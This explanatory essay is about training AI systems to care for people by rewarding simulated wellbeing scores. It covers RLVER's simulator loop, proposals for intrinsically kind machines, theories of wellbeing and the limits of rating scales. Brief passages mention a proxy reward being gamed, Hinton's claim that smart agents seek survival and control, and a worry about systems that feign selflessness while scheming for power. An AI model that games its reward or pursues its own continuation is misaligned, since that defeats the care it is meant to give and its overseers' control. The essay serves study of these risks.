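# Simulated wellbeing scores as a training signal for care in AI systems

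## Training an AI to care by rewarding simulated wellbeing

Developers who want an AI system to look after someone, such as a patient, a child, a person in distress or an animal, need a way to tell it during training when it is doing well. One option is to write a program that simulates the person or animal, let the AI practise caring for the simulated character, and reward the AI when the program's wellbeing score for that character rises. Research groups have trained language models this way since 2025. It is an open question how far the score should be trusted.

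### One training loop

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a conversational AI on simulated people, using a simulator that *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had built for testing chatbots. A language model plays each person from a written profile, which contains a personality, a backstory, a reason for wanting to talk and a hidden intention that the model may not reveal. In one example, an office worker puts forward an idea in a meeting, his boss cuts him off and says it lacks depth, his colleagues stare, and he goes looking for someone to talk to. His hidden intention is to get sincere praise and some sign that the other party is on his side. *RLVER* used 500 scenarios of roughly this kind for training.

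The worker describes what happened and the AI in training writes a reply. The language model that plays the worker then produces an analysis of the reply: what it was getting at, whether it fits the hidden intention, how a man with this profile would take it. The analysis ends in a number between −10 and +10. The program adds that number to a running emotion score, which lies between 0 and 100, and the language model writes the worker's next line in a mood to match the new total. After about eight exchanges the conversation stops (sooner, if the score drops to zero). The final score $e_T$ becomes the reward:

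$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

So if a worker starts at 50 and finishes at 78, the AI receives a reward of 0.78. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the AI's weights slightly, making replies from high-scoring conversations more likely and replies from low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the next batch of simulated people.

Rewarding an AI for simulated wellbeing is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares this to a video game in which the system tries to score points. Training changes the policy, which is how the system chooses an action in each situation. A chatbot's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. The simulator is the program that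 stands in for the care subject (a worker, patient, child or animal) and responds to the AI.

Other papers compute the reward differently. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) converts the simulated user's next emotion into +1, 0 or −1, while *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each reply that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. In the office worker's case, the same language model plays the subject and scores the AI's work, and no human takes part once the loop is running.

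The reward in such a loop is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the one that matters. Proxies can go wrong even without computers. Christian describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, then discovered that she was force-feeding the boy water, which increased the number of trips she was paid for.

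### Why practise on simulated people

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts. Wang and colleagues ran 32 conversations per update and report results up to at least update 350, or about 11,000 conversations. Recruiting 11,000 upset office workers would be expensive, though perhaps not impossible. Other care subjects, such as people with a very rare disease or the last few animals of a species, do not exist in such numbers.

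Feedback from real subjects is also slow. It may take weeks to see whether a conversation did someone good, and the main algorithm that Wang and colleagues used needs fresh conversations from the current policy before each update, so the waits would come one after another. If each update had to wait two weeks for a follow-up questionnaire, 350 updates would take more than thirteen years.

Simulation also avoids harming real people during training. A system that learns by trial and error has to say the wrong thing to learn not to say it. The model that Wang and colleagues started from did badly before its training: in 76% of test conversations the simulated user's score finished below 10, and early attempts at advice each lowered the score by around 4 points. Few people would let such a system practise on anyone in real distress. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI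 Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) lists safety among the advantages of learning by simulation, and gives the example of social animals, which can pick up survival skills by watching or rehearsing a dangerous situation without entering it. In care the danger is to the subject rather than the learner, which if anything makes the case for rehearsal stronger.

A simulator can also restart the same scenario. In one variant, Wang and colleagues sampled four conversations from each scenario so that the algorithm could compare them. For example, the same man might hear four different sets of replies after the same bad meeting. A real person can have that conversation only once, so we can only guess the effect of other replies.

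### Where the idea comes from

The idea of machines caring for people long predates machine learning. Christian begins with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a vast machine feeds, houses and medicates people who have stopped looking after one another. The technical work is recent. Early reinforcement learning relied on rewards that programmers wrote by hand, and such rewards have loopholes. Later researchers had systems infer a person's goal from watching the person act, which works only for things the person can demonstrate.

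Today's chatbots come mostly from a third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the AI to score well on it. Christian likens the result to whatever a focus group would approve of most. A wellbeing score changes the target from raters' approval to a numerical estimate of how the person receiving the output is doing.

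The best-known public call for AI that cares came from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, who said at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give their models "maternal instincts". He argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). Hinton thinks human dominance is the wrong way to deal with such a system because people will not keep control by "just outthinking them", as he put it a year later (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). In his view, safety therefore has to come from the system's own goals. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother.

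Hinton also expects that most caring systems would keep the maternal instinct even if they were capable enough to rewrite their own motives, because they would not want people to die. This is plausible, but a system that had acquired a slightly wrong version of care would have the same reason to protect that version. The argument makes it more important to get the training right the first time, but does not include a method for doing so.

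Hinton has kept repeating the proposal. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that in Toronto in spring 2026 he showed a slide on which the maternal AI wants people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential", and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) fairly describes it as a theoretical approach that nobody has demonstrated. Hinton has supplied an aim and an analogy, but has left the training method for others to find.

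### The intrinsic-kindness proposal

A candidate method was already in print. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, starts from a worry about mixed motives. RLHF supplies an extrinsic reward, one that comes from outside, for seeming helpful. Some researchers also give systems intrinsic motivations, rewards that the system generates for itself, such as curiosity or a drive to extend its own power to act. Put the two together, Hewson warns, and the product may look selfless while it schemes for power. His remedy is one more intrinsic motivation, kindness, which he defines as the motivation to maximise the reward of another individual. In slightly simplified notation, the model should choose its reply $a_t$ to achieve

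$$\max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{person}}(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the conversation including that reply, $a_{t+1}$ is the person's next message, and $R_{\text{person}}$ is the person's own reward function, meaning whatever that person is motivated to pursue. Hewson wants this to include things like autonomy and freedom, so the definition is broader than keeping people cheerful.

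Nobody can look up another person's reward function, of course, nor read their next message in advance. Hewson gets round both problems by assuming that the model can stand in for the person: the person wants what the model wants, and will say what the model would say. That gives an algorithm he calls "Naive Kindness":

1. The model reads a conversation and writes a reply.
2. The program appends the reply to the message history, which yields the conversation as the other person would see it.
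3. The same model writes the other person's next message.
4. The program swaps the names on the messages, so that the model now occupies the person's side of the conversation.
5. The program works out the rewards the model would have received in that position, and trains the model on them.

The rewards in the last step have two parts. One is the RLHF reward for the message the model wrote on the person's behalf. The other is an intrinsic reward based on the model's original reply, which, from the person's side, is the feedback. Hewson does not specify the form of this intrinsic reward.

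An RLHF reward measures how good a message is as the output of an AI assistant. If a program applies it to the simulated person's message, the model earns reward for leading people to write messages that raters would have liked from a chatbot. It is hard to see why that should track anyone's wellbeing. Hewson acknowledges an underlying problem, which is that the model has to assume that individuals want the same things it does, "which will be far from the truth". He also points out that RLHF probably damages the model's ability to take another's perspective, and that kindness to one person does not help a third party whom that person wants to hurt.

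The paper reports no experiment. Hewson's longer paper extends kindness to every individual the model knows of, over all future time, and separates the part of the network that predicts other people from the part that acts. It says the approach "lacks experimental validation" and leaves for later the question of how to infer other people's reward functions, which it calls crucial. So there is no evidence either way on whether intrinsic kindness works. The systems that researchers have trained are broadly similar, in that they simulate a person and base the reward on how the exchange goes for that person. But Wang and colleagues do not cite Hewson, and they use a separate language model as the simulator and an explicit score instead of a borrowed reward function.

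### Three quantities and four conditions

In a loop of this kind, "wellbeing" might refer to three things that are easy to confuse. Suppose the office worker were real.

His wellbeing is how well his life goes for him, which no instrument can measure directly. It includes whether he sleeps that night, whether he ever speaks in a meeting again, and perhaps, if his idea did lack depth, whether somebody helps him see that.

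A wellbeing score is a number meant to represent wellbeing. If the worker filled in a questionnaire a week after the conversation, or wore a device that recorded his heart rate, the score would come from a real subject. He might fill in the questionnaire carelessly or claim to feel better than he did, and then the score would not match his wellbeing.

A simulated wellbeing score is the number that a computer model of him produces, like the 78 in the example above. Only this score enters the training loop. It may also measure less than its name suggests. The instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their simulator define the emotion score by whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue, which leaves out his sleep that night and his next meeting. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the simulator, call the genuine emotional responses of real users the most authentic feedback.

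The AI is trained to raise the simulated score in the hope that this will improve wellbeing. This works reliably only if four conditions all hold, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. For example, a simulation that perfectly imitates how people answer a questionnaire still produces bad answers if the questionnaire is bad.

- The score is valid. When it comes from a real subject, it measures that subject's wellbeing and not something else, such as politeness or a passing mood.
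- The simulator is faithful. It responds to what the AI does as the real subject would, and its score comes out where the real subject's score would have come out.
- The score survives optimisation. It has to go on tracking wellbeing after training has pushed it up hard, when the AI is producing replies unlike any that people had in front of them when they first checked the score.
- The behaviour transfers. What the AI learned with simulated subjects has to do real ones good, including people whom no profile in the training set resembles.

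## What wellbeing is and how it is measured

Checking whether a wellbeing score is valid requires some idea of what makes a life go well, and philosophers have disagreed about this since Plato. Carers who followed different theories would sometimes do opposite things.

### Three theories of wellbeing

In an invented case, a woman named Ruth is eighty-one, lives alone and is happy. Her son broke off contact four years ago, but Ruth believes that he works on a ship, can rarely phone and thinks of her every day. She has stopped seeing her friends because she would rather stay near the telephone. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* has a similar example, a woman who is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her.

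Hedonism is the view that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes to Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration. On this view, Ruth is doing well. A hedonist carer would leave her belief alone, and might even forge a postcard from the ship if there was little risk of her finding out.

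The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most wanted, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, without your knowing you were on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Ruth is on a small version of the machine. Hedonists can reply that pleasure is easiest to get indirectly, since people who value friendship for its own sake end up enjoying it more. We would therefore expect people to recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. The encyclopedia treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone.

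Simple hedonism also implies that, if an oyster feels faint contentment and moments of pleasure can be added up, a long enough oyster life is worth more than eighty good human years. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality, but critics have long replied that something other than pleasantness must make them higher.

Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what you want. Ruth wants her son to love her, and he may not. Her belief that he loves her does not fulfil that desire, so on this view the forged postcard does not improve her wellbeing, and the carer should write to the son instead. These theories became dominant with welfare economics because choices reveal preferences, which are easier to measure than pleasure.

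But people want things that are bad for them. Ruth also wants to stay by the telephone, and a carer who served only her current wishes would leave her there. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Supplying it would satisfy many desires without doing the addict any good. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole handles this case, but not the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he cannot imagine any other life. Another version of the theory counts what a person would want if fully informed. John Rawls's example against it is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

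Some philosophers will accept that counting grass is the best life for her. The deeper difficulty, which goes back to Aristotle, is that desire theories seem to get the explanation backwards. Ruth wants her son's love because she thinks it worth having, so it is odd to say the love would be good for her because she wants it.

According to objective list theories, several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in themselves, and not only because people enjoy or want them. Ruth lacks friendship, and she does not know the truth about her son. A carer who followed such a list would invite her old friends round and would probably look for a gentle way to tell her the truth.

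The usual complaint is that this is elitist, since it counts things as good for Ruth that she neither enjoys nor wants. One response is a hybrid theory, on which friendship and knowledge benefit people only when they also bring some pleasure or satisfy some desire. Another is to add autonomy to the list. A third is to separate the theory of wellbeing from the ethics of interfering. Ruth could be better off knowing even though nobody has the right to force the knowledge on her. This third response works for human carers, who have principles besides promoting wellbeing. An AI whose only reward was a wellbeing score would have no such principles unless its designers added them separately.

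### Whether one theory fits every subject

Most philosophers assume that a single account of wellbeing covers everyone whose life can go well or badly. Others have proposed separate theories for adults and children, for humans and other animals, or for disabled and able-bodied people.

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, goes further and doubts that "wellbeing" has one meaning. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, she points out that a development economist, a doctor and a good friend having a heart-to-heart use different standards of doing well, because they consider different goods and set different thresholds. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* describes one of her examples, in which a social worker assesses Masha, who is pregnant for the first time. The social worker who asks about Masha's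 wellbeing mostly wants to know whether she can provide for the child, while a friend asking the same question would want to know something else.

Alexandrova argues that the context changes at least some of what "wellbeing" means, so she rejects the reply that the social worker is just asking about one part of Masha's wellbeing. Her practical point holds even if she is wrong about the word's meaning. In her view, we can't deduce from hedonism that a quality-of-life questionnaire for diabetics measures wellbeing, because nothing connects such an abstract theory to such a specific questionnaire. She wants theories of intermediate generality, which start from the kind of subject in question and from which scientists can work out what to measure and why.

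Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, argues against her pluralism and proposes a framework built on the capability approach, which looks at what people are able to do and to be. On both views, someone designing a score should start in much the same way, by specifying whose wellbeing it measures before choosing a scale.

### The main instruments

Five kinds of instrument cover most of what researchers use with adults.

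| Instrument | What the person answers | Period covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Current feelings, at random prompts during the day | The moment | Varies by study |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Five statements, such as that one's life is close to one's ideal, each rated 1 to 7 | Life as a whole | 5 to 35 |
| PERMA Profiler | 23 questions, each rated 0 to 10 | Life in general | Averages from 0 to 10 |
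| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, each rated 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) | The last two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
| EQ-5D-5L | Five kinds of health problem, each at one of five levels | Today | One of 3,125 profiles, converted to a weight |

Experience sampling comes closest to measuring wellbeing as hedonists define it and leaves little room for faulty memory, but it is expensive and its interruptions are a nuisance to participants. The Day Reconstruction Method is a cheaper substitute in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) used it with 909 employed women and found that the results closely matched earlier ones from experience sampling.

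On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives overall by their own standards. The PERMA Profiler is closer to an objective list. It is named after the five elements of wellbeing that the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It has three questions on each element and eight more on negative emotion, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness.

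The PHQ-9 is a scale of nine depression symptoms. Clinicians commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The scale can show that someone is doing badly, but a score of 0 means only that the person reports none of the symptoms. That person could still have no friends and nothing to do.

Ruth would score well on nearly all of these measures. She feels cheerful when the prompt arrives, is satisfied with her life, and has no symptoms of depression. She would score well even on the PERMA questions about relationships, which are about whether she feels loved, because she does. A questionnaire based on an objective list still records Ruth's beliefs about the items on it, so a questionnaire alone cannot distinguish her from a woman whose son really is on a ship.

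### Health profiles and quality-adjusted life years

The EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Suppose Ruth, who has a bad hip, reports moderate problems with walking, none with washing and dressing, slight problems with usual activities, moderate pain, and no anxiety or depression. Her profile is 31231. Health economists convert each profile to a weight on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. States that people consider worse than death have negative weights.

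The weights usually come from surveys of the general public. In one common method, interviewers ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given health state. An answer of six years gives that state a weight of 0.6.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines the weight with time. If a person spends $t_i$ years in a state with weight $w_i$, then

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i w_i t_i$$

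Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Ruth's profile has a weight of 0.6 and she will live another eight years. Without treatment she can expect $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$ QALYs. A hip replacement would put her at 0.4 for half a year while she recovers and at 0.8 for the remaining seven and a half, which comes to $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 7.5 = 6.2$. The operation would therefore add 1.4 QALYs, and a health service can compare that with what the same money would buy elsewhere.

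This is a sensible way to compare hip replacements. But her son would affect the calculation only if learning the truth about him made her anxious or depressed, and telling her would then count only as a loss.

### Remembered and experienced wellbeing

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others found that memories of painful episodes depend heavily on the worst moment and the ending, and hardly at all on how long the pain lasted. People who look back on an experience therefore do not simply add up how it felt.

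Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 outpatients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These extra minutes were uncomfortable but less painful than the minutes before them. Patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and afterwards rated their total discomfort on a ten-point line.

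The final minutes were less painful in the extended group (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10), and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). The worst pain was about the same in both groups. Across all patients, the length of the procedure barely predicted how unpleasant they remembered it being, with a correlation of about 0.10.

The trial establishes that a gentler ending improves the memory of a colonoscopy without changing the worst of the experience. It does not show that patients prefer more pain to less, as people sometimes summarise it, because total pain (average pain multiplied by average duration) was roughly equal, at about 97 in the extended group and 99 in the other. Memory did not depend only on the peak and the end, since average pain predicted the rating better (0.56) than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). The effect on behaviour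 was weak. About 53% of the extended group came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the rest, and the difference became statistically significant only after adjusting for medical history.

Both numbers could reasonably be called wellbeing. Someone running a clinic for frightened patients may care about how patients remember a visit, because that affects whether they return, but someone who wants them to suffer less should use the minute-by-minute ratings. A carer scored by a questionnaire at the end of each hour-long visit would have a reason to make the last five minutes pleasant, regardless of how the rest of the visit went.

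### Adaptation and response shift

People also adapt to changes in their lives, though not always fully. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman and colleagues, compared 22 lottery winners, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the neighbours at 3.82, a difference small enough to be chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96. That is well below the neighbours' rating, so the study doesn't show that people adapt to anything, although writers often cite it as proof. It also has no measurements from before the wins or accidents. Richard Lucas (2007) used long-running household panels in Germany and Britain, which did have earlier measurements, and found that life satisfaction dropped substantially when people became disabled and recovered little over the following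 years.

A score can recover for at least three reasons. The person's life may have improved, perhaps because they found new activities. Their feelings may have recovered while their life remained worse in other ways, which hedonists would count as a full recovery of wellbeing and others would not. Or only the way they answer may have changed. If Ruth moves into a nursing home and starts to compare herself with the other residents, she may rate her health at 70 when last year she would have rated the same health at 60.

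Quality-of-life researchers use the term response shift for changes over time in how people translate their own quality of life into answers. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) warn that such changes could be mistaken for adaptation. In surveys a median of seven weeks apart, they asked the same respondents to rate things for which the correct answer was the same for everybody. Only about half of the variation in people's general tendency to give high or low numbers persisted between surveys, compared with nearly 90% of the variation in how much of the scale they used. The respondents were online workers going about their ordinary lives, so a serious illness or a move into care could well change people's use of the scale more.

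### Different people, same scale

The same study shows most clearly how much people differ at a single time in how they use a rating scale. Its 3,358 respondents rated their happiness, life satisfaction and other aspects of life with a slider from 0 to 100. They also answered 18 calibration questions, some of which asked them to rate features of a simple image, such as how dark a circle was. Everyone saw the same circles, so the differences in their ratings came from how they used the slider, apart from any caused by carelessness.

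Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers per person described those differences well. In simplified form, person $i$ answers

$$r_i = a_i + b_i\,\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the answer the average respondent would give to the same question, $a_i$ moves all of a person's answers up or down, and $b_i$ stretches or compresses them. Someone with a high $a_i$ gave high numbers for the circles and tended to give high numbers for happiness too.

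Correcting for response errors and differences in scale use cut the apparent inequality in wellbeing (its variance) by more than half. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and so on, but it did change several of the corresponding results for anxiety. To test the method, the researchers also had people rate their own height on the 0 to 100 slider. After the correction, those ratings matched their height in physical units more closely.

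Comparing the same person's answers over time removes the effect of a constant tendency to answer high. It does not correct for a person who uses a wider range of the scale than others do, or who begins to use the scale differently.

### Comparing average happiness

A more radical objection would hold even if everyone used a scale in the same way. Survey answers show that "very happy" is above "pretty happy", but not how far above. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) writes this as $R = r(H)$, where $H$ is a person's happiness, $R$ is the answer, and $r$ is a function that we know only to be increasing.

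Suppose two groups answer a three-point question as follows.

| | Not too happy (1) | Pretty happy (2) | Very happy (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 |
| Group B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 |

Group A's higher average depends on the choice to label the answers 1, 2 and 3. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as big as the step below it, then "very happy" should count as 4. The averages become 2.30 for A and 2.35 for B, so B now looks happier. The order can reverse because A has fewer people at the bottom and B has more at the top. If A had at least as many people above every dividing line between answers, no relabelling that kept the answers in order could put B ahead.

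Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the problem is almost universal. The answer categories are broad, and we do not know how happiness varies among people who tick the same box. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that happiness has a bell-shaped distribution in each group and estimating its mean and spread. Bond and Lang show that this does not fix the ranking either. If happiness $H$ in a group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $e^{cH}$, for any positive $c$, puts everybody in the same order and has the average

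$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{cH}\right] = e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Let group A have $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and group B $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1.2$. A has the higher average, but with $c = 1$ the exponents are 0.70 for A and 0.72 for B, so B has the higher average after the transformation. With a large enough $c$, $e^{cH}$ always gives the group with more spread the higher average, while $-e^{-cH}$ always gives it to the group with less. One of the two can therefore reverse any ranking unless the spreads are exactly equal, which they never quite are in real data.

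Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings and could reverse all nine with transformations they consider plausible. The working paper with the replications, also titled *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists the findings, which include the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, comparisons between countries, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. They also tested whether different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected that assumption.

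### The defence of self-report

Defenders of happiness surveys accept the mathematics but dispute how strangely a person would have to use the scale before it mattered. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, present evidence that people use scales in a roughly linear way, so that each step stands for about the same difference. In German panel data, they found that reversals of the results were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

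Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, made this testable with a measure of how non-linear a relabelling is. For a scale with $K$ answers, let $\Delta$ be the list of gaps between neighbouring labels, scaled to add up to 1. The cost of the relabelling is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest value it could have:

$$C(\Delta) = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{maxSD}(\Delta)}, \qquad \mathrm{maxSD}(\Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{K-2}}{K-1}$$

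Equal steps have a cost of 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole range has a cost of 1. In the three-point example above, counting "very happy" as 3.5 ties the two groups, and anything higher puts B ahead. At 3.5, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6 of the range. Their standard deviation is 0.1 and the maximum possible is 0.5, which gives a cost of 0.2, so the ranking holds for every relabelling with a cost below 0.2.

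They then ran experiments on how people use scales, and found that most people use them in a linear or nearly linear way and that extreme departures are rare. Using these results, they reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 wellbeing papers in leading economics journals. A plausible relabelling of the scale could reverse the sign of roughly 25% of the estimates. If any relabelling is allowed, the figure rises to about 60%, which leaves around 40% that no relabelling can reverse. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely than average to be reversible. The experiments also suggest that differences within a category, which worried Bond and Lang, matter little in practice, because a question with a few possible answers gave nearly the same results as one with a continuous slider.

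This is a fairly good defence of claims such as "unemployment makes people less satisfied", but a weaker defence of claims about the size of an effect. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even mild departures from linearity can substantially change estimates of how much extra income would make up for losing a job.

The sizes of score changes matter in a training signal. Suppose a way of talking to people moves five of them from 50 to 54 and one from 30 to 12. The sum of the scores goes up by 2, so a system that maximises the total will adopt it. But if a point near the bottom of the scale stands for only 12% more suffering than a point in the middle, people are worse off overall. A social scientist can compare medians instead, because their ranking stays the same however the scale is relabelled, as long as the order of its points is kept. Medians work less well for training, because the fall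 from 30 to 12 doesn't change the median and a system trained to raise it would have no incentive to prevent that fall.

Another argument for self-report is that the alternatives are also bad. Only Ruth feels her mood, so anyone else who rates it has to rely on what she says and does.

### Subjects who cannot report

Infants, people with advanced dementia and animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so their scores come from observers or instruments. To rate pain in young children, nurses often use the FLACC scale, which gives 0 to 2 points each for face, legs, activity, crying and how hard the child is to console. The PAINAD scale for advanced dementia similarly rates breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. Both scales run from 0 to 10. Animal researchers also score facial expressions, and in mice they rate the eyes, nose, cheeks, ears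 and whiskers.

All of these measure pain or distress, and an animal with a low score may still not have a good life. Physiological measures capture a wider range of states but are hard to interpret. The hormone cortisol, for example, rises when an animal is frightened, but also when it mates or plays hard. Preference tests come closer to a desire theory. Researchers measure how hard an animal will push a heavy door or how often it will press a lever to get something, such as company or nesting material. These tests work only for options that the animal can perceive and compare, which excludes vaccination.

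The choice of theory matters more when the subject cannot correct a mistake. Hedonism is easy to apply to babies and mice. Desire theories are harder to apply to a newborn, who has few desires, and to someone whose desires have changed as their mind has changed. Suppose Ruth has advanced dementia and asks every afternoon whether her son has phoned. Ten years ago she told her friends that she never wanted anybody to lie to her, however ill she was. If her son hasn't phoned, a carer who says "he phoned this morning" gives her a pleasant afternoon but overrides the only considered wish she ever expressed about it. A facial-expression scale cannot determine whether the pleasant afternoon or the wish matters more.

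### How far carers' ratings differ from patients' own

When people can also rate themselves, researchers can compare their answers with other people's ratings of them. The most thorough evidence concerns children. In a meta-analysis of 119 studies of emotional and behavioural problems, Thomas Achenbach and colleagues (1987) found an average correlation of 0.60 between the ratings of two people in the same role, such as two parents. The average correlation between children's own reports and those of parents, teachers or others was only 0.22, which means that one rating accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A later meta-analysis of 341 studies by Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) found an overall correlation of 0.28 between different kinds of informant. These studies concern problems rather than wellbeing as a whole, but mood is central to both.

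This kind of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the adults are wrong. A teacher and a child see different parts of the child's day, and a ten-year-old may have reasons not to admit they are miserable. Adults and children also tend to agree more about things anyone can see, such as walking or eating, than about feelings.

Family carers generally rate the quality of life of people with mild or moderate dementia lower than those people rate it themselves. People with dementia may not notice some losses or may have adapted to them, and exhausted carers tend to give lower ratings. Each explanation would require a different correction, and when a person can no longer speak, there is no self-rating to help choose between them. It would be risky to train a system on carers' ratings of people who cannot speak and assume that the ratings are as accurate as they were when those people could.

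### Choices a designer has to make

Anyone who writes a simulator that outputs a wellbeing score has to take a position on these disputes, if only by default. Alexandrova, in an interview that Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* quotes, asks that a definition of wellbeing be simple, measurable and "fit for purpose". That standard is helpful because a designer does not have to settle what the good life is for everyone. A simulator that trains a system to calm children before an injection can probably use a pain and distress scale. The designer of a simulator that trains a companion for people like Ruth cannot use such a scale, and has to decide whether a pleasant false belief should raise the score.

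The next decision is what time span the score should cover. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer a mode aimed at users' long-term wellbeing, because how good people feel can differ from how well they are doing. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, while somebody scrolling through social media may enjoy it and know that it is doing them no good. The paper recommends measuring delayed results such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. If Ruth's carer tells her the truth, her score will be terrible that evening and probably for some months, but if her friends then start to visit again, it may be higher after two years than it would otherwise have been. A simulator that stops after a week will always score the postcard higher, but one that runs for two years has to predict how an eighty-one-year-old will respond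 to bad news and may get it wrong.

Finally, the judge of a person's wellbeing could be that person at the time, that person looking back, a relative, a clinician or the general public, whose preferences supply the weights for the EQ-5D. Anderson and colleagues also ask whose interests should count, since what suits one user can harm other people. They want users to choose how much the system challenges them and to be able to overrule it. That is reasonable for most adults, but a baby cannot make these choices.

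The office worker's simulator in *RLVER* has an answer to each of these questions built in. It measures his wellbeing mainly by his enjoyment of the conversation (hedonism) and partly by how well the conversation meets his hidden intention (desire theory). A language model assigns the score, which covers only the conversation itself.

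## How a simulated subject produces a wellbeing score

A simulator that outputs a wellbeing score needs a state, a rule for how the AI's actions change that state, and a way to turn the state into a reward. In *RLVER*, a language model supplies nearly all of this. Other simulators use equations, and comparing *RLVER* with them makes it easier to see what a language model adds and what it leaves uncertain.

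### Bodies described by equations

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up sugar (glucose) from the blood, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin keeps glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can lower it enough within an hour or two that the person passes out. Many researchers who want an AI to choose the doses train it on the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova.

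The simulator's state is the amount of glucose and insulin in different parts of the body. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes three sub-models, for the gut, glucose and insulin, each of which is a set of differential equations. Greatly simplified, the equation for glucose in the blood is

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = P + M - U - K$$

where $P$ is what the liver releases, $M$ is what arrives from recent meals, $U$ is what the tissues take up and $K$ is what the kidneys remove when the level is very high. Insulin reduces $P$ and increases $U$, but only after a delay, because an injected dose takes time to reach the blood. Different parameters give a different patient, who might absorb insulin more slowly or respond to it less. The open-source version has 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), and *The impact of temporal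 resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a version with 300.

By default, a virtual sensor gives a glucose reading every three minutes. The AI receives the reading along with information about meals and earlier doses, then chooses the next dose. The program runs the equations forward and returns a new reading. The AI does not control when the patient eats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) randomises the meals so the AI cannot memorise a timetable.

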